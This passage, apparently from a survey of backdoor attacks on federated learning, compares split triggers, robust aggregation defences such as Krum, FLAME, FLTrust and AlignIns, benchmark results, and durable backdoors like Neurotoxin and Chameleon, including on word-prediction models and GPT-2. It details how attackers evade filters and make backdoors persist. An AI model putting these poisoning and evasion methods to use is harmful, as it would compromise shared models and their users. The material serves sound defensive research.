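Xie and colleagues found that the whole pattern worked better than any piece, and in their example images of digits no single piece changed the prediction. This suggests that the model learns one trigger that needs all its parts. However, Lian and colleagues tested every combination of pieces and found that one piece can be enough. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole pattern's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. One piece alone achieved an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained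 on pieces, and none of the 60 needed all four.

The simplified model behaves the same way if the attack continues. Clients that train on the whole pattern stop learning once its total score reaches 1. Each bar then scores about 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5 and too low to trigger the backdoor alone. Clients that train on single bars keep learning until each bar scores nearly 1, and every bar passes the threshold in the seventh round. Real networks don't simply add up evidence, but a client that trains on only one bar still has to make that bar sufficient to trigger the backdoor.

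A split backdoor lasts longer when the attackers' pieces of the trigger overlap. When each attacker on CIFAR-10 trained on two neighbouring pieces instead of one, the attack success rate was 10 to 14 points higher after 100 honest rounds. This rate was about the same as with the whole trigger, although each poisoned image had half as many altered pixels.

### Pieces in the corners

Splitting the trigger helped when its pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 9.6 points below the whole trigger's when the bars were close together, 3.8 points above it when they were 8 pixels apart, and 16.6 points above it with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars from close together to the corners raised the split attack's ASR by 28.5 points but the whole trigger's by only 2.3. With the corner layout, the split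 attack also led on a second network (by 10.0 points), on grey versions of the same photographs (18.5) and on traffic signs (2.6).

Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their tests, pieces in the four corners did badly on all three image datasets. They suggested that a convolutional network cannot connect pieces that far apart, because it looks at small neighbourhoods of pixels. But if each piece works alone, the network does not have to connect them. The attack schedule may explain the conflict, because Xie and colleagues tested the corners with scaled one-off updates, while Lian and colleagues tested them only with unscaled updates over many rounds. Corner pieces also did badly on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at two training passes, and Lian and colleagues did not repeat those runs with more passes. They do not know whether the gain comes from the distance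 between the pieces or from their position at the edge of the image.

The corner results are also less secure than the main ones. Lian and colleagues added these runs after seeing the main results and call them exploratory. Five seeds are also few: if splitting made no difference, all five would agree in direction by chance one time in 16. All the experiments used patches on images, and all except the runs with defences used averaging on the server, so the results may not carry over to natural triggers or text.

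### When the server picks at random

The original tests of repeated attacks included every attacker in every round. Liu and colleagues objected that an attacker cannot arrange this. In a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the server instead picked clients at random. The split attack had an attack success rate of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a fixed pattern with the same number of pixels. On handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

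Dao and colleagues attribute this to attackers taking part in different rounds, so that their pieces of the trigger no longer reinforce one another. They found that the split attack grew stronger and lasted longer under conditions like the original ones.

Lian and colleagues' results only partly support this. On Fashion-MNIST with the small convolutional network, putting all four attackers into every round cut the split attack's deficit from 54 points to 21, but on MNIST the deficit barely changed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split attack had almost no deficit at the end of the attack under either schedule. Too little local training may be another reason for Dao and colleagues' result, especially the near-total failure on handwritten characters. That failure resembles the ones that Lian and colleagues removed with more training passes.

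### Split triggers against defences

With equal numbers of attackers, splitting the trigger did not make the attack stealthier in the compact layout. Lian and colleagues tested three rules that filter or reweight updates: Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust. Under these rules, the whole trigger had an ASR of 9.4% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10, and the split trigger 3.0% to 8.8%. The rules also accepted a smaller share of updates from the split-trigger attackers than from the whole-trigger attackers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both attacks stayed below 3%. Clipping with noise stopped neither attack on CIFAR-10, where the whole trigger reached 71.5% and the split trigger 60.7%.

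Dao and colleagues tested RFA and FoolsGold, the two rules that the split attack had supposedly evaded. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern reached 81.0% under RFA and 86.5% under FoolsGold, while the split pattern reached 61.6% and 22.6%. These results give no sign that split updates are harder to catch, though they do not prove that they are easier, because part of each gap was there without any defence.

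Many defence papers use the split attack as a standard test. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used it, 11 on defences and four on attacks, and all of them measured only the whole pattern. They chose the papers by hand, so the count may not represent the field. A low ASR for the whole pattern doesn't directly show that each piece has stopped working, and an attacker could use a surviving piece by itself. So far this is a gap in the testing rather than a known failure. In Lian and colleagues' own trial of repairing backdoored models, no piece kept working after the whole pattern had failed.

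These papers may also have made the test too easy. The usual layout puts the pieces close together, and splitting the trigger this way tends to weaken the attack on colour photographs. A defence that stops this version may not stop the same attackers when they all use the whole trigger or spread the pieces out.

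## 2021 onwards: finding malicious updates by comparing them

A server that can see every client's update can compare the updates and discard, or give less weight to, any that stand out. The idea predates backdoor attacks on federated learning and comes from research on training one model across many machines in a data centre, where some machines might crash or return nonsense.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

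In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how to train safely when up to f of n machines may send anything, which computer scientists call Byzantine behaviour. They proved that plain averaging, like any other fixed weighting, cannot withstand even one such machine, because that machine can cancel what the others send and replace it with any other result. The model replacement attack, which appeared more than a year later, uses the same arithmetic.

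The server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That works against one bad machine but fails against two. One sends a vector so far away that it shifts the average of all the updates, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) Each update Δᵢ gets a score

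s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over only the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The server applies the update with the lowest score and throws the rest away. The rule needs n to be greater than 2f + 2.

Suppose each update is a single number, four honest clients send 1, 3, 5 and 8, and an attacker sends 50. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 20, 8, 13, 34 and 3,789, so Krum picks 3, the update with the lowest score. The plain average would have been 13.4.

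Two simpler rules treat each weight of the model separately. The median rule takes the middle value among the clients' updates, which is 5 in this example. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest of the m values and averages the others:

trimmed mean = (Δ₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₋ₖ₎) / (m − 2k)

Here Δ₍₁₎ is the smallest value, Δ₍₂₎ the next, and so on. With k = 1 the result is (3 + 5 + 8)/3, or about 5.3.

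Krum's guarantee requires honest updates to resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that their typical distance from the true gradient is small compared with the gradient's length. For ten clients, two of them malicious, their formula requires a distance below a sixth of that length. Non-IID data across clients breaks the first assumption. The second also fails near convergence, because honest updates then mostly cancel out, leaving an average that is small compared with their scatter.

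Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, usually works better in practice than Krum, but for years it had no theoretical guarantee. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust, with bounds that are never worse than Krum's. These bounds limit the error in estimating the average honest update. That matters most against an attacker who wants to ruin the model, since a backdoor may need only a small error in the right direction.

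### How the older rules handle backdoors

Each update in the example now has a second number, for a weight that only the backdoor uses. The honest clients send (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0), and the attacker sends (4, 1). The attacker's update has the lowest score, 4, and the next lowest is 6, so Krum picks the malicious update and the second weight rises by 1. Plain averaging would have raised it by 0.2.

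Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same effect in 2018, in a round of word-prediction training with 1,000 clients. The honest updates were widely scattered, so Krum was likely to choose the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the clients. In a test by Bhagoji and colleagues with one malicious client among ten, Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the global model still became good at its main task.

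Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the median protects against model replacement, but it reduced accuracy even without an attacker. Their word predictor reached 16.2% accuracy when trained with a median-based rule, compared with 19.3% under averaging. This is probably because about 94% of the model's weights represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data. If fewer than half of a round's clients use a word, the median change to its weights is zero and the model learns nothing about it.

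In an image network, nearly every client changes nearly every weight, and the median can even help an attacker. Suppose the honest values for one weight are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the attacker sends 1. The average is 0.2 but the median is 1, because the honest values are so far apart that a modest malicious value falls in the middle.

### Filters built with backdoors in mind

Many later methods compare the directions of updates instead of the distances between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

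cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change it.

FoolsGold, from 2018, penalises clients whose updates are too similar. Clients that train on the same backdoor repeatedly push the model in the same direction, while honest clients with non-IID data should differ. The server keeps a history of each client's updates and compares it with every other client's history. The more similar the closest match is, the less weight the client receives. The method does little against a lone attacker, because no other client submits similar malicious updates. It also requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next.

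FLTrust, from 2020, needs a small clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it in every round and obtains a reference update Δ₀. Each client then gets a trust score,

tᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

and the server rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ before averaging them with the trust scores as weights. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This seems too strict for many tasks. Lian and colleagues ran FLTrust with 100 images, which a company could often collect without touching any client's data. It is a better objection where the clients' data are unlike anything the company can get.

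The robust learning rate, from 2021, holds a vote on every weight. The server counts +1 for each client that wants to raise weight j and −1 for each that wants to lower it, and then sets that weight's step size:

ηⱼ = η if |Σ sgn(Δᵢⱼ)| ≥ θ, otherwise −η

Suppose ten clients vote on whether to raise or lower a weight, and the threshold θ is 6. If they split nine to one, the margin is 8, which meets the threshold, so the server moves the weight in the direction of the average update. If they split six to four, the margin is only 2, and the server moves the weight the opposite way. The rule is meant to reverse the attacker's push on weights that matter only to the backdoor, where honest votes should split about evenly. It also reverses the average update wherever honest clients really disagree.

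Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined a filter with the clipping and noise of 2019. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance, 1 − cos, between every pair of local models.
2. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, that groups models lying close together. The smallest allowed cluster contains just over half of the clients, so at most one can form, and the server rejects every model outside it.
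3. It takes the median length of all the updates, including rejected ones, as a bound S, and clips the remaining updates to it.
4. It averages them.
5. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation λS to every weight.

Earlier clustering defences sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, so they threw out honest clients even when nobody attacked. An attacker who planted several different backdoors at once could also get one of them into the larger group. FLAME instead looks for a single majority cluster, without fixing the number of groups. Nguyen and colleagues do not expect this filter to catch everything, because an attacker controls both the angle and the length of its update. FLAME therefore filters out models at a wide angle to the others, clips long updates, and adds noise to counter what remains. Anyone who reimplements it will find a mismatch in the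 paper. The argument in the text is that scaling an update leaves its angle unchanged, but the published algorithm compares whole models, whose angles do change.

FLAME derives the noise from differential privacy, with λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), and concludes that enough of it makes the model free of backdoors. It proves this for linear models and relies on experiments for neural networks. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8, so the noise on each weight would be nearly five times the median length of an entire update, and no network could learn under that much noise. A λ of 0.001 adds far less noise, but it corresponds to an ε of about 4,800, which is too high for the privacy guarantee to rule out anything. Any protection FLAME gives at usable noise levels therefore has to be shown by experiment.

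Nguyen and colleagues report that, in their own tests, FLAME effectively removed backdoors in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection for connected devices, with a negligible effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs.

DeepSight (2022) clusters the clients' models partly by how they respond to random inputs. The server feeds these inputs to each model and records the output of the last layer, so it needs no real data. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on a newer attack, implemented DeepSight with 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds.

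Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that a single cosine similarity can miss a backdoor, because the backdoor can sit in a small share of the weights while the update as a whole points in an ordinary direction. Comparing clients in pairs also works badly on non-IID data, where honest updates already point in many directions. Their method, AlignIns, calculates two numbers for each update. The first is its cosine similarity with the current global model. The second is the share of its k largest entries whose sign matches the majority sign across clients for the same weight.

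The server then measures how unusual each number is:

score = (x − median) / standard deviation

If five updates have sign agreements of 0.80, 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.50, the median is 0.79 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. The last update scores −2.4, and the others are within 0.3 of zero. The server removes an update if either of its scores is too far from zero in either direction, so it also removes updates that agree unusually well with the majority. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. A narrower limit removes more malicious updates but reduces accuracy on the main task.

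Xu and colleagues report that AlignIns resisted backdoors better than the existing defences they compared it with, on both IID and non-IID data. They also prove a bound on how much error AlignIns lets build up during training.

Results like these are difficult to compare across papers. Lian and colleagues reviewed papers that tested the split-trigger attack and found that those on FLAME and DeepSight did not report how many clients carried it out. In the AlignIns paper, 20% of clients did.

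### One benchmark for all of them

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark because of such differences. They found mismatched settings and also mistakes in published code. One attack's code included a copy of DeepSight with a mistake that badly weakened the defence's ability to detect malicious updates. The benchmark software includes 14 attacks and 17 defences.

The benchmark's CIFAR-10 experiments started with a ResNet-18 network trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers, to 74% accuracy. Each defence then ran for 300 attack-free rounds so that the model could adjust to it. Ten of the 100 clients then attacked for 300 rounds, poisoning 20 of every 64 training images. The benchmark reports the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 of those rounds.

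The table gives the results for a fixed patch of 5 by 5 pixels and for edge cases, the rare genuine inputs used in the 2020 attack. Two of the detectors appear here for the first time. RFLBAT compresses the updates to a few dimensions and clusters them. FLDetector predicts each client's update from its history and flags clients whose updates do not match the prediction. The last column shows the share of malicious updates that each detector caught in the fixed-patch test.

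| Defence | ASR, fixed patch | ASR, edge cases | Caught, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 58.2% | 46.6% | – |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | – |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 54.0% | – |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | – |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | – |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | – |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | – |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 11.5% |
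| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 10.4% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 46.9% | 36.2% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 41.9% | 20.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 83.0% |

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server doesn't know, and it removed exactly that many. With this information, it looks like the best detector. The edge cases still kept an ASR of 35.4%, although the accompanying text puts it below 20%. Krum also stopped the patch much better than it stopped the edge cases. Later triggers, which an attacker fits to the shared model, were even more successful than the edge cases against nearly every defence in the table.

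The robust learning rate has the lowest average ASR for edge cases over 30 rounds, but the ASR peaked at 100% for both kinds of trigger. The patch still worked more than half the time for 97 rounds after the attack ended.

Six of the defences left the patch with a higher ASR than no defence. This can happen when a defence removes mostly honest updates, as FLAME did. Only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. Rounds with at least one attacker contained about 1.5 malicious updates on average, so FLAME must have been removing about four of every ten updates. The malicious share of the remaining updates rose from roughly 15% to 23%, so removing updates at random would have worked better.

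The comparison of the median, the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold with plain averaging may be unfair, because the server may have used different step sizes. Under plain averaging, the backdoor peaked at 70.5% and lasted 263 rounds after the attack. It peaked at 94.6% and lasted 20 rounds under the trimmed mean, and peaked at 90.9% and lasted 6 under the median. When Dao and colleagues varied the server's step size under plain averaging, larger steps likewise made the backdoor stronger during the attack and quicker to fade afterwards. They set the step to 0.1 for defences that have such a setting. If the server took full steps under the others, part of their high ASR comes from the step size. The paper does not list the step used for each rule, so this is a guess, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

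The ranking also changes with the attack and the data. When all the attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round, the trimmed mean cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.8%, while Krum left it at 75.8%. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled updates lay far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that have close neighbours. On handwritten characters, DeepSight caught 93.7% of the malicious updates when the trigger was a fixed patch, FLAME caught 69.4%, and Multi-Krum caught only 26.3%. Multi-Krum caught 2.1% for edge cases. In both tests, it was again given the number of malicious updates.

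### Why FLAME did so much better in another test

Lian and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10 against four attackers who each used the whole trigger. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 87.0% at the end of the attack.

| Defence | ASR | Malicious updates accepted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 5.2% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 63.5% | 86.5% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 21.8% | 81.5% |
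| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 100% | 86.6% |

Here Multi-Krum was given no inside information about the attack. It always dropped the two worst-scoring of the ten updates, which was usually enough because a round contained only 0.4 malicious updates on average. FLTrust accepted most malicious updates but still limited the backdoor, since it can give an accepted update a low weight.

FLAME rejected 78% of malicious updates in this test, leaving an ASR of 27.7%, but only 11.5% in the benchmark, leaving an ASR of 84.2%. Much of the set-up was the same. Both tests used ResNet-18 and 100 clients, picked ten clients at random per round, and had equally uneven data across clients. The triggers had 24 and 25 pixels. The benchmark's attack was also no stronger without a defence, when its ASR was 58.2%.

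Some of the differences should have made the benchmark's attackers easier to catch. They poisoned 20 of every 64 images, while the attackers of Lian and colleagues poisoned only 5. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a larger share of poisoned data turns a model further from the honest ones.

The number of attackers matters more. With ten malicious clients, about 25% of rounds contain two or more of them, compared with 5% when there are four. Malicious updates that resemble each other might be grouped into the majority cluster together, but this can't fully explain why FLAME missed so many. In the benchmark, about 41% of malicious updates arrived in a round with no other attacker. Since FLAME caught only 11.5% of all malicious updates, it must have missed at least 70% of those that arrived alone.

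Two other differences are more plausible explanations. Lian and colleagues had their attackers train for six passes over the data while honest clients trained for two, and longer training also widens the angle. Dao and colleagues give this setting only in their published code.

The other possible explanation is how the defences handle batch-normalisation statistics. ResNet-18's batch-normalisation layers store running means and variances of the signals passing through them, and a client sends these numbers along with its weights. If they are large, they can dominate any comparison between models. The first implementation by Lian and colleagues included them in the defences' comparisons, and all 20 FLAME runs on ResNet-18 broke down within eight rounds. After they excluded the statistics, the runs completed. The correction also lowered the ASR under Multi-Krum, but it raised the share of malicious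 updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%. Dao and colleagues do not say how their defences treat these statistics, but they warn that numerical instability or poor tuning could make FLAME's clustering misjudge honest updates.

The starting points also differed. The benchmark's model had 74% accuracy and had trained under FLAME for 300 rounds before the attack, while the other study's model started at about 83% without those rounds. Neither study varies these factors separately, so the 84.2% result is weak evidence against FLAME's design, but stronger evidence that a competent team can install FLAME and get almost no protection.

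### Honest clients removed by mistake

Dao and colleagues also counted false alarms in rounds without an attacker. FLAME rejected 39.3% of the honest updates, DeepSight 25.6%, RFLBAT 7.7% and FLDetector 5%. Multi-Krum rejected none, but only because it was given the number of attackers, which was zero.

FLAME can exclude many honest clients, because its cluster has to hold only a bare majority and non-IID data can put honest clients outside it. Average accuracy was only slightly lower with FLAME (72.6%) than with plain averaging (74.8%), but an average can hide the effect on clients like the owners of airline photographs whom Krum excluded.

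Rules that reweight or replace the average instead of removing clients reduced accuracy more visibly. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers, accuracy was 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median, 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold. The table does not name its dataset, but the numbers are consistent with CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The robust learning rate's low ASR is therefore weaker evidence that it defends against backdoors, because a rule that prevents a model from learning its main task will often prevent it from learning a backdoor too.

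In the experiment by Lian and colleagues, clean accuracy was about four points lower with FLAME than with no defense, and about one point lower with Multi-Krum. That loss is tolerable for some uses, but it affects honest clients in every round, including the many rounds in which nobody attacks.

### Comparing updates that the server cannot see

In its basic form, secure aggregation hides the updates that these filters compare. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that adding anomaly detection to it securely and efficiently was a difficult open problem. They also criticized Krum for publishing one client's model as the next global model, because others can partly reconstruct that client's data from it. FoolsGold and FLDetector need even more information, because the server has to keep each client's updates over many rounds.

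The robust learning rate comes closest to working with secure aggregation, since it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and secure aggregation could provide both. A malicious client could then submit 100 instead of 1 as a sign, so the server would also need proof that every submitted sign is in range, like the proofs in RoFL.

For the other filters, clients and servers have to compare updates under encryption or using secret fragments of them. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. It protects the updates from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about the data. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) instead starts with a secure aggregation scheme designed to withstand malicious clients, and discusses Krum as a rule for choosing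 among client updates. Even a perfect protocol of this kind would still repeat the filter's mistakes about honest clients, and nobody could inspect a rejected update to see what was wrong with it.

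## 2022 onwards: backdoors that outlast the attack

Clipping and filtering act while malicious updates are arriving. Once the attacker loses access or stops, only honest clients train the model. Most backdoors then fade, often before the provider deploys the model. Since 2022, several groups have designed backdoors that fade more slowly.

### Why backdoors fade

In the two-feature model, suppose the attacker has brought w₂ to 10 and then leaves. What happens next depends on the honest clients' data and on how they train:

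| Honest training | w₂ after 10 rounds | w₂ after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No data with x₂ ≠ 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with weight decay of 1% a round | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Some data with x₂ ≠ 0, which halve w₂ each round | 0.01 | practically 0 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction, including weights that don't affect the honest clients' predictions. If the backdoor needs w₂ to be at least 5, it lasts forever in the first case, 68 rounds in the second and one round in the third.

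Most of the weights that carry a backdoor probably affect many other kinds of input too, so honest clients change them for unrelated reasons and damage the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight that carries the backdoor. An honest update may push that weight back in any later round, so the backdoor is less likely to survive with each round. Honest updates largely cancel each other out late in training, which is why the backdoors of 2018 lasted longer when the attacker planted them late.

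### Weights that honest clients rarely change

Zhang and colleagues' attack, Neurotoxin, relies on the known tendency of gradient descent to concentrate most of the length of the honest clients' combined update in a small share of the weights. The attacker identifies the few percent of weights that changed most in the previous round's combined update and trains the backdoor without changing them. Neurotoxin therefore uses weights that honest clients rarely change, much as the edge-case attack of 2020 used inputs that they rarely have.

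Suppose the linear model has a third feature, and the trigger sets both x₂ and x₃ to 1. Honest clients have some data with x₂ ≠ 0 but none with x₃ ≠ 0. An attacker who wants the trigger to add 10 to the output, and trains in the ordinary way, raises both weights to 5. Honest training then returns w₂ to 0, which halves the trigger's effect. If the attacker notices that w₂ keeps changing and instead trains only w₃, raising it to 10, the trigger keeps its full effect.

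The experiments covered ten tasks, and the server clipped updates in all of them. One malicious client took part in each round of a limited attack period. The lifespans below use a 50% threshold for the attack success rate (ASR). CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

| Task | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, plain attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, trigger of several words | 40 | 11 | 67 |
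| Reddit, trigger of one common word | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Reddit, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

In the third test, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious.

The gain is not always this large. For Reddit triggers about roads in named places, which are rarer in the data, after 100 rounds of attack the backdoor lasted 159 rounds with the plain attack and 173 when the attacker avoided some weights. On CIFAR-100 with edge cases, the plain backdoor faded too slowly for Zhang and colleagues to measure its lifespan, because honest clients had almost no relevant data. Avoiding too many weights shortens the lifespan, because the backdoor becomes hard to train. In one Reddit test, the plain backdoor lasted 44 rounds. Avoiding 5% of the weights raised that to 197, but avoiding 45% cut it to 6.

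Random noise added by the server also changes the weights that honest clients barely update. In one test, a small amount of noise cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the plain attack's backdoor from 17 to 13.

Zhang and colleagues say that Neurotoxin has the same minor effect on clean accuracy as the plain attack. That holds on Reddit, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.3% during the Neurotoxin attack, and only to 65.2% during the plain one. It recovered in both cases. Dao and colleagues found a more basic flaw in the Neurotoxin experiments, which used the same backdoor data for training and testing. Some of the measured success may therefore come from memorised examples. The flaw affects both attacks, so it casts more doubt on the backdoors' absolute lifespans than on the comparison between the attacks.

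In GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights, the plain backdoor already lasted so long that Neurotoxin added little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. However, they began attacking GPT-2 at round 0 and the smaller network at round 2,000, so size was not the only difference.

Neurotoxin relies on the next honest updates resembling the last one. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had the attacker simulate the coming rounds instead. The attacker uses its own clean data to simulate the training of several honest clients, and looks for an update whose backdoor still works afterwards. In one test the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. At the end of training the backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the plain attack. Wen and colleagues designed the method for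 servers that clip updates, and report that it does not break other defences.

### Images that erase a backdoor and images that sustain it

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested which of the honest clients' images erase a backdoor. They planted a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one class of images at a time from the honest clients' later training data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing any other class made almost no difference.

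Training on car images erases the backdoor because they look like the backdoor images but are labelled "car". Dai and Li call such images interferers. Bird images, which they call facilitators, share the backdoor's label. When an honest client trains on bird images, this strengthens the link between the network's internal representation of a bird and the label "bird". If the network represents a car in front of a striped wall similarly, that training also sustains the backdoor.

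The Chameleon attack increases this resemblance. The malicious client first trains the layers that extract image features, so that the features of the backdoor images are close to those of the target class and far from those of their original class. It then freezes those layers and trains the final classification layer in the usual way.

With clipping on the server, Chameleon's backdoor for striped walls lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three other attacks. Its backdoor for cars with racing stripes lasted 264 rounds, compared with 70. Dai and Li suggest that racing stripes are harder to learn because they vary more in colour and position. On CIFAR-100, where the trigger was a bicycle on a black background, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 661 rounds, compared with 229 for Wen and colleagues' attack, 133 for the plain attack and 112 for Neurotoxin.

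The size of Chameleon's lead in the CIFAR-100 test depends on how unevenly the clients' data are distributed. Dai and Li control this with a parameter α, where a smaller value means more uneven data:

| Attack | Lifespan at α = 0.9 | Lifespan at α = 0.5 | Lifespan at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 661 | 261 | 393 |
| Wen and colleagues | 229 | 193 | 137 |
| Neurotoxin | 112 | 230 | 214 |

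At α = 0.9 Chameleon lasted almost six times as long as Neurotoxin, but at α = 0.5 it lasted only 13% longer. The lifespan of Wen and colleagues' attack falls steadily as the data become more uneven, while the lifespans of Chameleon and Neurotoxin follow no clear pattern. Results from a single setting are therefore a poor guide to how much better one attack is than another.

Backdoors did not generally last longer in a deeper network. When Dai and Li replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-34, the time the striped-wall backdoor stayed above 40% fell from 215 rounds to 13 for the plain attack, from 221 to 7 for Neurotoxin and from 1,120 to 567 for Chameleon. But the racing-stripe backdoor planted by Chameleon lasted longer in the deeper network. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that backdoors last longer in larger models, although image classifiers and GPT-2 differ in much more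 than size.

Chameleon's backdoors also faded sooner under defences that limit or filter updates. When the server added FLAME to clipping, Chameleon's bicycle backdoor lasted 102 rounds instead of 661. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 30 rounds and the plain attack's lasted 17.

### More attackers, fewer attacks

Liu and colleagues used their 14 combinations of trigger pieces to try to make the backdoor last. Each of 14 malicious clients sent a single scaled-up update. After 120 rounds of honest training, the ASR was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. For the older attack, which used four malicious clients with one trigger piece each, the rates were 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0%. Most of this advantage probably comes from having ten more attackers, since Lian and colleagues found much smaller gains when both attacks used 14.

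The timing of an attack can affect how long its backdoor lasts. *STAIN-FL* compared continuous with occasional poisoning in a system of four clients, one of them malicious, that learned to recognise crimes in surveillance video. The backdoor made the model overlook crimes filmed in low light. Under FedAvg, continuous poisoning reached an average peak ASR of 77.1% and occasional poisoning 56.7%. But in one configuration, the continuous attack's ASR fell below 25% for good after 53 rounds, while the occasional attack's took 250. Across all FedAvg configurations, the occasional attack's ASR took 336 rounds on average to fall that far.

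One possible explanation is that honest training between two malicious updates removes whatever conflicts with it, and the attacker then builds on what survives. But the evidence is weak, because one client in four is a large share, and a 25% threshold is low for a task with two answers, where an honest model will also miss some crimes.

Two papers from 2025 report backdoors that hardly fade. *SPA* makes the network's internal representation of backdoor images close to that of the target class, much as Chameleon does. Three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and the ASR then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, according to the paper. The backdoor was still working when training ended at round 3,000, so its full lifespan is unknown. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, the attackers adjust the trigger during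 training. On CIFAR-10 with FLAME running, they left after 400 rounds, and their backdoor stayed strong while Neurotoxin's gradually declined.

### Shared data and the server's learning rate

Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with several malicious clients and found that the benefit depended on whether those clients trained on the same data. When their datasets differed, the malicious updates pointed in different directions. Each client also chose a different set of weights to avoid, so together they changed more of the weights that honest clients use, and honest training erased the backdoor more easily.

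This result partly reflects how the software works. In Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, all attackers in a round see the same previous update and avoid the same weights. If the attackers avoided different weights, each must have estimated the honest update from its own data.

Dao and colleagues consider it more realistic for malicious clients to have different datasets because they are different devices. But an attacker with full control of those devices could copy one dataset to all of them, and the benchmark's threat model lets malicious clients share resources. Sharing data would make the malicious clients easier to detect for servers that look for clients with similar updates, as FoolsGold does.

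In the same benchmark, a higher server learning rate (the step size η) let the backdoor in faster and also removed it faster afterwards.

The two-feature model behaves in the same way. Take the earlier case where one of ten clients submits w₂ = 10 in every round and honest training halves w₂. With a learning rate of s,

new w₂ = w₂ + s · (1 + 0.45w₂ − w₂)

w₂ levels off at about 1.8 for any value of s. It gets 90% of the way there in 3 rounds when s = 1 and in 41 rounds when s = 0.1. After the attacker leaves, w₂ is multiplied by 1 − s/2 each round, so it loses 90% of its value in 4 rounds when s = 1 and in 45 rounds when s = 0.1.

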